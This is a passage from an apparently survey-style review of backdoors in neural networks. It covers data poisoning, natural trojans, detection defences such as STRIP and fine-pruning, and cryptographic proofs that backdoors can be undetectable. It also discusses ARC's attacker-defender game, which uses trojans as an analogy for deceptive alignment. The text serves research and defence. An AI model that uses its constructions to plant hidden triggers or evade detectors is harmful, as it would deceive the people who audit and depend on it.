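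For triggered reviews, the low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training, and the high-frequency ratio was typically about a hundredth of the ratio for clean reviews, which grew gradually. The model's error on the trojan's mapping fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly, while its error on the clean mapping fell slowly. Wu and colleagues conclude that models learn trojans faster because trojans are closer to pure low-frequency mappings.

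This conclusion follows largely from dividing the task into triggered and clean reviews. Every triggered review has the same label, so a model that has learned the trojan gives almost the same output for all of them. The measurement confirms that a constant answer is easy to fit, but it leaves out how the output changes when the trigger is added to a clean review. Adding one trigger word changes the input only slightly but can reverse the output, which looks more like a high-frequency feature.

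Wu and colleagues also based a defence on this account. It rescales the clean mapping towards lower frequencies so that the model learns it sooner, and it reduced the average success rate of four attacks to below 15%. Two of those attacks used a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. But the defence also restricts how many weights training can adjust and uses a few dozen clean examples to steer the updates, so its success can't be credited to the frequency rescaling alone.

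### Learning curves, and what a trigger costs

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, vary how much the poisoned images count in training. Their classifier minimises

L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λ‖w‖²,

where w is the list of weights, D is the clean training set and P is the set of poisoned images. The number λ controls regularisation, the penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier simple. Setting β to 0 gives a clean classifier, and setting it to 1 gives an ordinary poisoned one. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images as β goes from 0 to 1. If it falls steeply at the start, the classifier needs very little exposure to learn the trigger.

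The initial slope follows from a short derivation. At the best weights w*, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as β grows. The weights must therefore shift by

dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(P, w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the training loss curves around w*. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on triggered test images gives the slope. The result is a sum of influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much each training example affects the loss on each test example. The same calculation works for any group of training images, so it treats the trigger exactly as the ordinary-learning view says it should.

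Cinà and colleagues applied the method mainly to simple classifiers that separate two classes, such as 7s and 1s. The curve fell faster when they poisoned more images, made the trigger larger or more visible, or weakened the regularisation. In classifiers flexible enough to learn both tasks, the loss on clean images hardly changed.

With strong regularisation, however, some classifiers were accurate on clean images and didn't learn the trigger at all. To see why, suppose that a trigger of k bright pixels has to raise a linear classifier's score for the target class by m to change the answer. If the weight is spread evenly, each pixel needs a weight of m/k, which adds k × (m/k)² = m²/k to the penalty. A 3 × 3 trigger adds m²/9, and a 6 × 6 trigger adds m²/36, a quarter as much. This matches the finding that classifiers learn larger triggers faster. Cinà and colleagues also measured the weights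 directly and found that those of linear classifiers grew as β increased, while more flexible classifiers could learn the trigger without this growth.

The result is compatible with the claim that a trigger is an easy feature, although it seems to count against it. The rule "this mark means 0" is much simpler than the rules for recognising digits, but a classifier that follows both is still more complex than one that only recognises digits. Strong regularisation can penalise this added complexity so much that the classifier doesn't learn the extra rule. It would penalise a rare natural feature in the same way.

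Deep networks usually have spare capacity, but they didn't always learn the trojan either. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on photographs from ten classes, using a patterned overlay as the trigger. At a poison fraction of 5%, ResNet-18 followed the trojan on 42% of triggered images after 10 epochs, and ResNet-50 followed it on 81% after 50 epochs. At 15%, the figures were 88% and 95%. Clean accuracy was at least 95% throughout. The learning slope, which ranges from −1 to 1, was less informative for these networks because it was above 0.9 in every case, even though how well the trojan worked varied widely.

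### A decoy for the trigger

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, gave a network an easier place to store the trojan. They added a two-layer branch that ran from the input straight to the final classifier, alongside the much deeper main network, and averaged the two outputs. Early in training on poisoned images, the short branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network for all five attacks they tried. In a plot of the internal features after one epoch of training with a *BadNets* trigger, most triggered images formed a tight cluster in the short branch but were scattered in the main network, often near images of their true class.

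Zhu and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since linking the trigger to the target class takes only a few neurons while the clean task needs more depth. Their defence trains both the short branch and the main network, then discards the short branch along with whatever it has learned. But the short branch also learns some of the clean task, and when the trigger is complex the main network may learn it first, so they add penalties that push the two branches' features and predictions apart.

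The experiment shows that a network tends to learn the trigger through a simple path when it has one. Zhu and colleagues also compared ordinary networks, which have no such branch. In a ResNet-18 already trained on other photographs, the internal features of poisoned images formed a fairly separate group, but in one trained from scratch, they were thoroughly mixed with those of clean images. A trigger may therefore be an easy feature and still share features with the clean task.

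### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

In robust statistics, a defender can sometimes find bad data by looking for outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this doesn't work for trojans without further assumptions. Finding outliers requires some knowledge of what good data look like, for example that the values roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

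An attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs in ordinary photographs, such as a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the correct "cat" labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. The attacker may not need to change the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to images from CIFAR-10 made networks more likely to classify them as "deer".

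The argument also applies to trained networks. If an honest person could have collected the attacker's dataset, training on it could produce the same networks whoever collected it, so no test of the finished network could show whether someone added the hats on purpose. This doesn't help an attacker whose data would look strange to anyone, such as hundreds of 9s with the same white mark and the label 0. The argument rules out a detector that works for every possible trigger, but not detectors that work on artificial triggers.

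Khaddaj and colleagues examine the assumptions behind existing defences. Many defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group among the network's internal features, but an attacker who knows this can design the images to blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Some assume that learning the poisoned images doesn't help with clean ones, but it can when the attacker keeps the correct labels. Other methods guarantee protection if common features are enough for good accuracy, but many useful features in real datasets are rare.

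Their alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as anything that is either present or absent in an image, and write g(k) for a network's average performance on images with φ when exactly k of its training images have φ. The images used to measure performance are not among those k. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

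the improvement from one more example. A strong feature needs few examples. To estimate these quantities for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned dataset. They then developed a cheaper approximation that finds and removes the images with the strongest feature, and report that it works against a range of standard attacks.

They defend the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature by pointing out that an attacker could otherwise use a stronger natural feature with better results, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. The assumption also gives critics of the ordinary-learning view some support. Triggers may be features like any other, but a successful trigger is probably unusually strong, and a defender might be able to measure that.

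### Trojans that nobody planted

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues looked for natural trojans in 54 models they downloaded from trusted sources. Forty were image classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and 14 were language models. They report finding 315 trojans, with at least one in every model.

The researchers started with known attacks and searched for patterns of the same type that already worked. For triggers that change pixels, they used the usual formula for a planted trigger but let the mask m and the content δ vary with the image. They adjusted m and δ by gradient descent to make the network give the chosen answer, with a penalty that rose steeply as the change approached a size limit. For most attacks, they searched with 300 images for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models, then measured the success rate on the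 full test set. They counted a pattern only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated.

The table shows average results for 20 CIFAR-10 models. They come from the pattern found in each model that was most successful at making it classify images of any class as a single target class.

| Type of pattern | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced with part of another image | 99.95% |
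| Faint change to the whole image | 95.53% |
| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Patch that varies in content and position | 83.58% |
| Change of colour or style by a filter | 67.99% |
| Slight warping of lines | 31.50% |

Some natural trojans were very effective. In an ImageNet model from the official website of the software library PyTorch, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the target class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made one language model misclassify 90% of them. All 14 language models had triggers of ten words or fewer that worked more than 80% of the time.

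The total of 315 depends on what counts as a success, and the required success rate is less clear than the size limit. Tao and colleagues treat the 31.5% average for warping as a sign that no natural trojans of that type exist, but call averages between 58% and 69% for three other types reasonable. Counting the replacement of half a picture as a trigger is also generous, and they acknowledge that its success is unsurprising.

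Tao and colleagues trace natural trojans mainly to the training data. Patterns found using three CIFAR-10 models usually worked on other architectures too, mostly more than 70% of the time. They also trained three networks on different random samples of 80% of the data and searched each network for a patch. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two networks between 81% and 96% of the time. Any two of these samples share about 80% of their images, so some similarity is expected. Still, the results fit the idea that the networks learned the same simple feature from the same data.

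### The TrojAI searches

A second set of searches comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that produced the benchmark of the same name. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), examines natural trojans in several ways. The researchers mostly call these "natural vulnerabilities", since "trojan" suggests that somebody intended the weakness.

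The researchers treated a clean model as a candidate for containing a natural trojan if at least half of the best detectors from the programme's research teams misclassified it. In most rounds of the competition, between 4% and 14% of clean models qualified. To see what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared them with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each as large as the candidate group. Candidates had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. In some rounds, they came disproportionately from one dataset. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and being misclassified doesn't prove that a model contains a natural trojan.

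The researchers then searched directly for triggers in a round of traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background, and ran each search five times from different starting points. The small patches on the sign matched the planted triggers most closely. On average, patches worked slightly less well on trojaned models than on clean ones, but only the trojaned models had a long tail of small patches on the sign with very high success rates.

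Much of that tail consisted of the planted triggers themselves. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models and whose original class had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as that trigger, and many looked like it. After the researchers removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the results for clean and trojaned models were similar. This is some of the better evidence that a trojan adds a narrow rule. Zhang and colleagues predicted in *Cassandra* that trojaned networks would be easier to fool in general, but these were not. The test covered only one kind of change to one kind of image, though, and the models had received varying amounts of adversarial training.

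Another part of the work defines a natural vulnerability more loosely, as any feature that affects a model's error rate but not the correct answer. The researchers trained a network on satellite photographs and tested whether its errors depended on the time of day, month, location or cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times with a z-score of −14.3 (a z-score beyond about 2 in either direction is usually considered significant). They tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, which exaggerates the score. Changing the error rate is also very different from forcing a particular answer, as a trigger does.

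The report's chapter on natural trojans in large language models covers only planted triggers, in two families of models, LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2. The researchers measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word as it processes text. In Gemma-2, models with a trojan gave more attention to their own trigger word than a clean model or a model with a different trigger did. The researchers leave natural trojans in these models to future work, so the evidence for natural trojans in language models comes mainly from the 14 smaller models that Tao and colleagues tested.

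### Whether planted triggers differ in degree

Reese and colleagues argue that planted and natural triggers may come from the same learning process and still differ enough for a defender to tell them apart. They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, because the triggers planted in TrojAI models worked almost every time, while comparable patches on clean traffic-sign models were less reliable.

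Success rates alone don't support such a clear division, because some of the natural patches that Tao and colleagues found were smaller than planted ones and worked more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training may explain part of the disagreement. Tao and colleagues could not find a working patch within the size limit for a network with very strong adversarial training, although the network's clean accuracy had also fallen from 75.8% to 56.1%.

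Better evidence that planted triggers differ from natural ones comes from defences that work on the former and fail on the latter. One such defence, STRIP, lays other images over a suspect image and checks whether the network's answer changes. A planted trigger tends to keep forcing the same answer, so an unusually stable answer is suspicious. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP in 20 ImageNet models on natural patches that worked on every class. It missed fewer than 20% of triggered images in only four models. They explain that natural triggers rely on features the network also uses for clean images, so the overlaid images interfere with the triggers.

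Evidence from fine-pruning supports the same conclusion. This defence removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network. It was designed to remove planted trojans, but it hardly affected the natural ones. Planted triggers may therefore depend more on neurons that the clean task leaves idle, as *BadNets* found in a traffic-sign network. If so, a trojan could leave a detectable trace even though the network learned it in the ordinary way.

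The overlap between planted and natural triggers is a problem for trigger inversion. Tao and colleagues ran three existing trigger-inversion tools on their clean models, and the tools found 24, 53 and 65 effective patches. A defender who treats every such patch as proof of tampering will reject many clean models, but requiring a smaller or more reliable patch risks accepting models with real trojans.

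## The view that a trojan can be present without any detectable change

Every signature described so far depends on how the attacker inserted the trojan. For instance, the raised row of final-layer weights can't appear if the attacker freezes that layer before training. According to the third view, all signatures depend on the method in this way, and an attacker who chooses a suitable method leaves no trace that a defender could find. The argument for this view comes from cryptography, where researchers can prove that no feasible test will tell two things apart, instead of showing that particular tests fail.

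### Defining undetectability

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns a classifier that does well on the bank's test cases but keeps a secret key for itself. With the key, the company can work out how to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

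Formally, the attacker has two algorithms. One trains a classifier h̃, which answers +1 or −1, and produces a key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Unlike the white mark on a 9, the alteration can differ from one input to the next.

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing the attacker's training algorithm with an honest one. Both involve random choices, so each can produce many different classifiers from the same data. A test A examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier trojaned. Its advantage is

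|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|,

where h comes from the honest algorithm. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The trojan is undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. Negligible means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction as n grows.

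Under this definition, every efficient detector has an AUC of almost exactly 0.5. If a detector scored trojaned classifiers above clean ones noticeably more than half the time, a defender could train a clean classifier, compare its score with the suspect's, and tell whether the suspect is trojaned noticeably better than by guessing. An undetectable trojan also can't noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

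### Query access and access to the weights

A defender with query access can run a classifier on any input but can't look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a trojan to any classifier, whatever algorithm trained it, and that no polynomial-time test based on queries will detect it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

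The proof also establishes the stronger result that even a defender who can read all the weights can't find, in polynomial time, a single input on which the trojaned classifier and the original disagree. Trigger inversion therefore fails against this trojan. Nor would any feasible comparison of the two classifiers on inputs whose labels the training data did not determine find a changed inductive bias.

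Weight analysis might still detect this trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who inspects the network, and they acknowledge that an inspection may reveal it.

They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. This drastically changes how the network responds to further training, but the trojan isn't the cause, because the rewriting works equally well on a clean network. A user could also detect the rewriting by checking whether the weights change during training.

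The result for a defender with full access to the weights is much narrower. It covers learners that use random features, which set the weights of a hidden layer at random and never train them. In the main example, called random Fourier features, the classifier is

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

The values gᵢ and bᵢ are chosen at random, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a trojan in this classifier that no polynomial-time test will detect, even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers.

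The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard, even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Its proof assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard, which researchers link to the difficulty of finding a small group of points that are all connected to each other hidden in a large random graph.

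Random-feature learners are an extreme case of the lazy regime because their hidden features don't change during training, so the theorem doesn't cover networks in the feature-learning regime. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for this reason. In practice, people usually train the whole network by gradient descent, and whether the trojan could survive this training is an open question.

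Researchers also disagree about how much power this trojan gives its owner. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the key allows much smaller alterations than those that fool ordinary classifiers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reply that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger alterations than the key provides. If so, the same search must work about equally well on clean classifiers, since otherwise it could be used to detect the trojan. The key would then add little to a weakness that clean classifiers already have.

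The random-feature result shows that a trojan can change the learner in a way that no efficient test reveals. An attacker who controls the random numbers changes how the learner sets its initial weights, and therefore its inductive bias in the strict sense. A trojan can also be built into the architecture, which is part of the learner's own inductive bias. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a trojan survives complete retraining.

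### Undetectability against unlimited computing

Bogdanov and colleagues remove the limit on the defender's computing time for a different class of networks. These networks can be deep, but the first layer must be random and frozen, and must compress n input values into a smaller number m. The later layers can learn freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

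They prove that for any efficient way of training such networks, an attacker can use a modified version that produces almost the same distribution of results. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling the two apart, however long it runs. This distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 values into m = 100, the bound is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the sense Goldwasser and colleagues require.

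The trojan's key lets the attacker pair any input with a distant one that produces nearly the same output, rather than force a chosen answer. A system might then treat two very different inputs as a match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find distant inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

Even a defender with unlimited computing, who could find such pairs by exhaustive search, could not use them to tell a trojaned network from a clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, though no efficient algorithm can find them. In effect, the attacker has a nearly ordinary network and knows where one of its weaknesses is. The natural trojans that Tao and colleagues found were also weaknesses of clean models, but anyone could search for those. Here the trojan consists almost entirely of the attacker's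 knowledge, so a detector has almost nothing to find in the network.

### The choice of clean networks

All of these results compare trojaned networks with a specified set of clean ones, and the choice of set affects what "undetectable" means. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) requires the clean networks to behave cleanly, but not to resemble the networks that any ordinary training procedure produces. A trojaned network could meet that definition and still look odd beside the networks people actually train. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a similar limitation in a 2024 extension of the theory to more kinds of network and to language models, in which even the honest networks have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

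*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences based on the weights failed against its trojans, and proves that a trojan can be undetectable in an idealised setting. There is still no full proof for ordinary trained networks. Extending the proof to them would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.

### A game between attacker and defender

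Even if a defender can't tell whether a model has a trojan, it may be possible to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that was interested in trojans partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training. The models in the game are functions that take a string of bits and answer 0 or 1, and both sides know the class F of permitted functions. The game has four steps:

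1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

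The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the trojaned one. The attacker must also choose the original function f before seeing the trigger x*. Otherwise the attacker could start with an f that already treats x* as an exception and produce the trojaned function f* by removing the exception.

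With unlimited computing, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can approach certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

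To win, the defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. Each sample must be small enough that it probably misses the inputs the attacker altered. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker alters a fraction ε of inputs equal to one in a million. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, or 200,000, so each has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered input. The probability that the defender loses is then at most about 3 × 1,000/200,000, or 1.5%.

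If ε is as large as 1/VC(F), the strategy can fail. The attacker can choose D so that it covers only a set of inputs that F can label in every possible way, then change the answer only on the trigger. No one can infer the correct answer on the trigger from the answers on the other inputs.

This defence works because of inductive bias. A trojaned function that differs from the original on very few inputs is unusual for its class, so a learner that sees only its ordinary behaviour will tend to arrive at a more typical function. The defender only needs to learn what an unaltered function would have output, which doesn't require detecting a change in the suspect function.

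However, the learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. For a defender limited to polynomial time, Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the same voting strategy with a faster learner. They show that the reverse isn't true by constructing a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, but in which any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. Defence is trivial for this class because the attacker has no permitted f* to choose.

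Decision trees provide a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree tests single bits of the input, one after another, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that is k tests deep receives one input in 2ᵏ. If two trees disagree on the trigger but on very few other inputs, at least one of them must send the trigger to a deep leaf. Random inputs rarely reach deep leaves in a tree of moderate size. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, all the leaves more than 20 tests deep together receive fewer than one input in 1,000. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and flag it if the leaf is too deep. Like a signature, this check uses the mechanism that produces the answer, but it only works when the defender has the triggered input.

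Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and a polynomial-time defender who has both the circuit and the trigger can do almost no better than guess whether the circuit was changed.

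A defender can also try to neutralise a trojan without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's outputs, which cancels the effect of small alterations to the input. This works only if the correct answers vary smoothly from input to input and the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to repair a suspect model with less work than training a new one. Christiano and colleagues note that its approach succeeds for some mathematically simple kinds of function, but the paper also proves that no method can do so for every distribution of data.

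### Trojans from ordinary training

These theorems show that undetectable trojans can exist, but not that poisoned images and ordinary training would produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning not to meet their definition of undetectability, because existing defences can find the statistical traces it leaves in a network's internal features. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuit, although a trained network could plausibly be hard to interpret in a looser sense, in their view.

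One impossibility result does apply to poisoned data and ordinary training. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no single detector can work against every attack on every kind of data if the number of possible training examples is infinite. Every detector then has a worst case in which it does no better than guessing, even if the defender has the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is finite, a reliable detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. For 28-by-28 images in 256 shades of grey, the detector would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images if clean and poisoned data may overlap by 1% and the detector may err 10% of the time.

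A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that clean images are completely random patterns and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret list of such patterns. Each poisoned image looks like a clean one, so the defender can detect the poisoning only when the same image appears twice. Real photographs are not random patterns, and attackers usually leave more obvious traces. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific situations, but that a detector has to assume something about the attack.

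*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't plant a trojan whose trigger rule is too hard for any efficient learner. If training does plant a rule for what counts as a trigger, anyone can use the trained model to classify new inputs by checking whether the trojan fires. The training procedure is therefore a way to learn the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many examples can repeat it.

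Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Each side had 10,000 examples of triggers. The table shows average accuracy on new inputs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Rule that defines a trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
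|---|---|---|
| One number, at a secret position in a list of 16, is large | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| A secret combination of all 16 numbers is large | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| A particular sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| A particular writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the secret combination, the attacker's models were 82% to 87% accurate on their own training examples but didn't learn a rule that worked on new ones. This fits the view that a trojan is ordinary learning, because poisoning can plant only what the network could have learned anyway. It also supports the claim that signatures depend on the insertion method. According to Kaneko, every known trojan with cryptographic protection puts its secret into the model through something other than labels, such as the training randomness or direct changes to the weights.

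The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which a defender with only a suspect model lacks. In a further experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text, and Kaneko searched for examples with an existing trigger-inversion tool. The defender could reconstruct the rule for sets of up to eight strings, but usually failed with ten. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a trojan, and the theorem covers only reconstruction.

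A defender who can observe training escapes some of the impossibility results. In the circuit construction, the attacker uses a secret key to make the change, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with that key could easily recognise the trigger. They suggest that records of how a model was trained might help in a similar way. In the random-feature case, checking the algorithm and the data isn't enough, because the attacker uses both as agreed. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify that they were truly random. Goldwasser and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for proving that a company trained a model as agreed, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The client must also know exactly what training to ask for, which is often the expertise they are paying for.

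## Whether learning a trigger must alter behaviour on clean inputs

An attacker who only poisons the training data cannot use cryptography to hide the result, so the trojan might always change how a network treats clean inputs. Trained networks are too complicated to calculate this change directly. Researchers have instead studied classifiers simple enough to solve, comparing the weights learned from poisoned data with those learned from clean data. In these classifiers, the effect on clean inputs depends largely on how much clean data vary in the direction of the trigger.

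### Triggers in unused directions

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so it can give that pixel any weight, and so use it as a trigger, without changing its score for any clean image.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example is enough in this situation, and that the trojaned classifier treats clean inputs exactly as a clean one would. Their learner chooses the list of weights f that minimises

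½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x),

where the sum runs over training examples x with labels y of +1 or −1, and C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. The attacker adds one example, rv, with the label +1. Here v is the unused direction and r is the strength of the poison.

The proof splits the weights into a part along the trigger, kv, and a remainder, g. Clean examples have no component along v, so their scores depend only on g, and the score of the poisoned example is kr. The quantity to minimise becomes

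[½‖g‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y g·x)] + [½k² + C max(0, 1 − kr)],

where the sum now covers only clean examples. The first bracket is the clean training problem and the second involves only the trigger. Training solves them separately, so g is the clean classifier. If r is greater than 1/√C, the second bracket is smallest when k = 1/r, which gives the poisoned example a score of 1. The attacker can then flip any input by adding a large enough multiple of the same pattern. When Peinemann and colleagues added an input that was always zero to real datasets, the clean and trojaned linear models gave the same predictions, to two decimal places, on 100 test examples.

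This is the clearest known case of a trojan that adds a narrow rule and changes nothing else. The trojan is still visible in the weights, because clean training would have given the unused direction a weight of zero. The proof also relies on a poisoned example that contains only the trigger. A poisoned image in *BadNets* also contains an ordinary 9, so its wrong label affects the weights the network uses to classify clean 9s.

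If there is no unused direction, the attacker can choose one at random, since in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given example. A strength slightly above nτR guarantees success, where n is the number of training examples, R is the length of the longest one and τ is an upper limit on the cosine between the trigger and any of them. With 1,000 examples and τ = 0.1, the poisoned example would be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one. In practice, much shorter poisoned examples worked, and on three of seven datasets they were no longer than the longest clean example.

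For this general case, Peinemann and colleagues prove only a limit on the average error on clean data, which still allows a trojaned model to disagree with a clean one on individual inputs. They also report a modest drop in performance in some experiments. They extend the attack to ReLU networks, under assumptions that best suit very wide networks in the lazy regime, but the exact match on clean inputs holds only for linear models.

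### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask more generally when a class of classifiers has enough capacity for a trojan. They define the class's memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data.

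For example, suppose clean inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true rule labels those above 5 as positive. If the learner can only use classifiers of the form "above a threshold", the clean data fix the threshold at 5, so it must label 12 as positive and the memorisation capacity is 0. If it can also use classifiers of the form "between two thresholds", the upper threshold can be anywhere above 10. The learner can then label 12 either way without any error on clean data, so the capacity is 1.

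Manoj and Blum show that this capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable to trojans when the learner picks any classifier that makes no training errors. They describe a successful attack as getting the learner to learn two classifiers in one.

Stricter training requirements can sometimes expose poisoned data. Suppose that a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a margin of γ, so every example is at least γ from the decision boundary, and that the trigger moves an input by at most γ. An image and its triggered copy are then at most γ apart, but because they have opposite labels, they would have to be at least 2γ apart for a classifier to separate them with margin γ. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner required to keep the clean margin can't fit a training set with enough poisoned examples. A learner that does fit them must have a smaller margin, so here the trojan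 has to change the decision boundary. Researchers would have to measure whether margins also shrink in real networks.

### A neuron that researchers can solve exactly

In most real data, clean inputs vary at least a little in the direction of the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve a small model of this case. The clean data form two Gaussian classes, bell-shaped clouds of points with the same spread, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker moves a fraction π of the first class (the source) by αv and labels those points as the second class (the target). The direction v has length 1, and α is the strength of the trigger. Since π is a share of one class, π/2 of the whole training set is poisoned.

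The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

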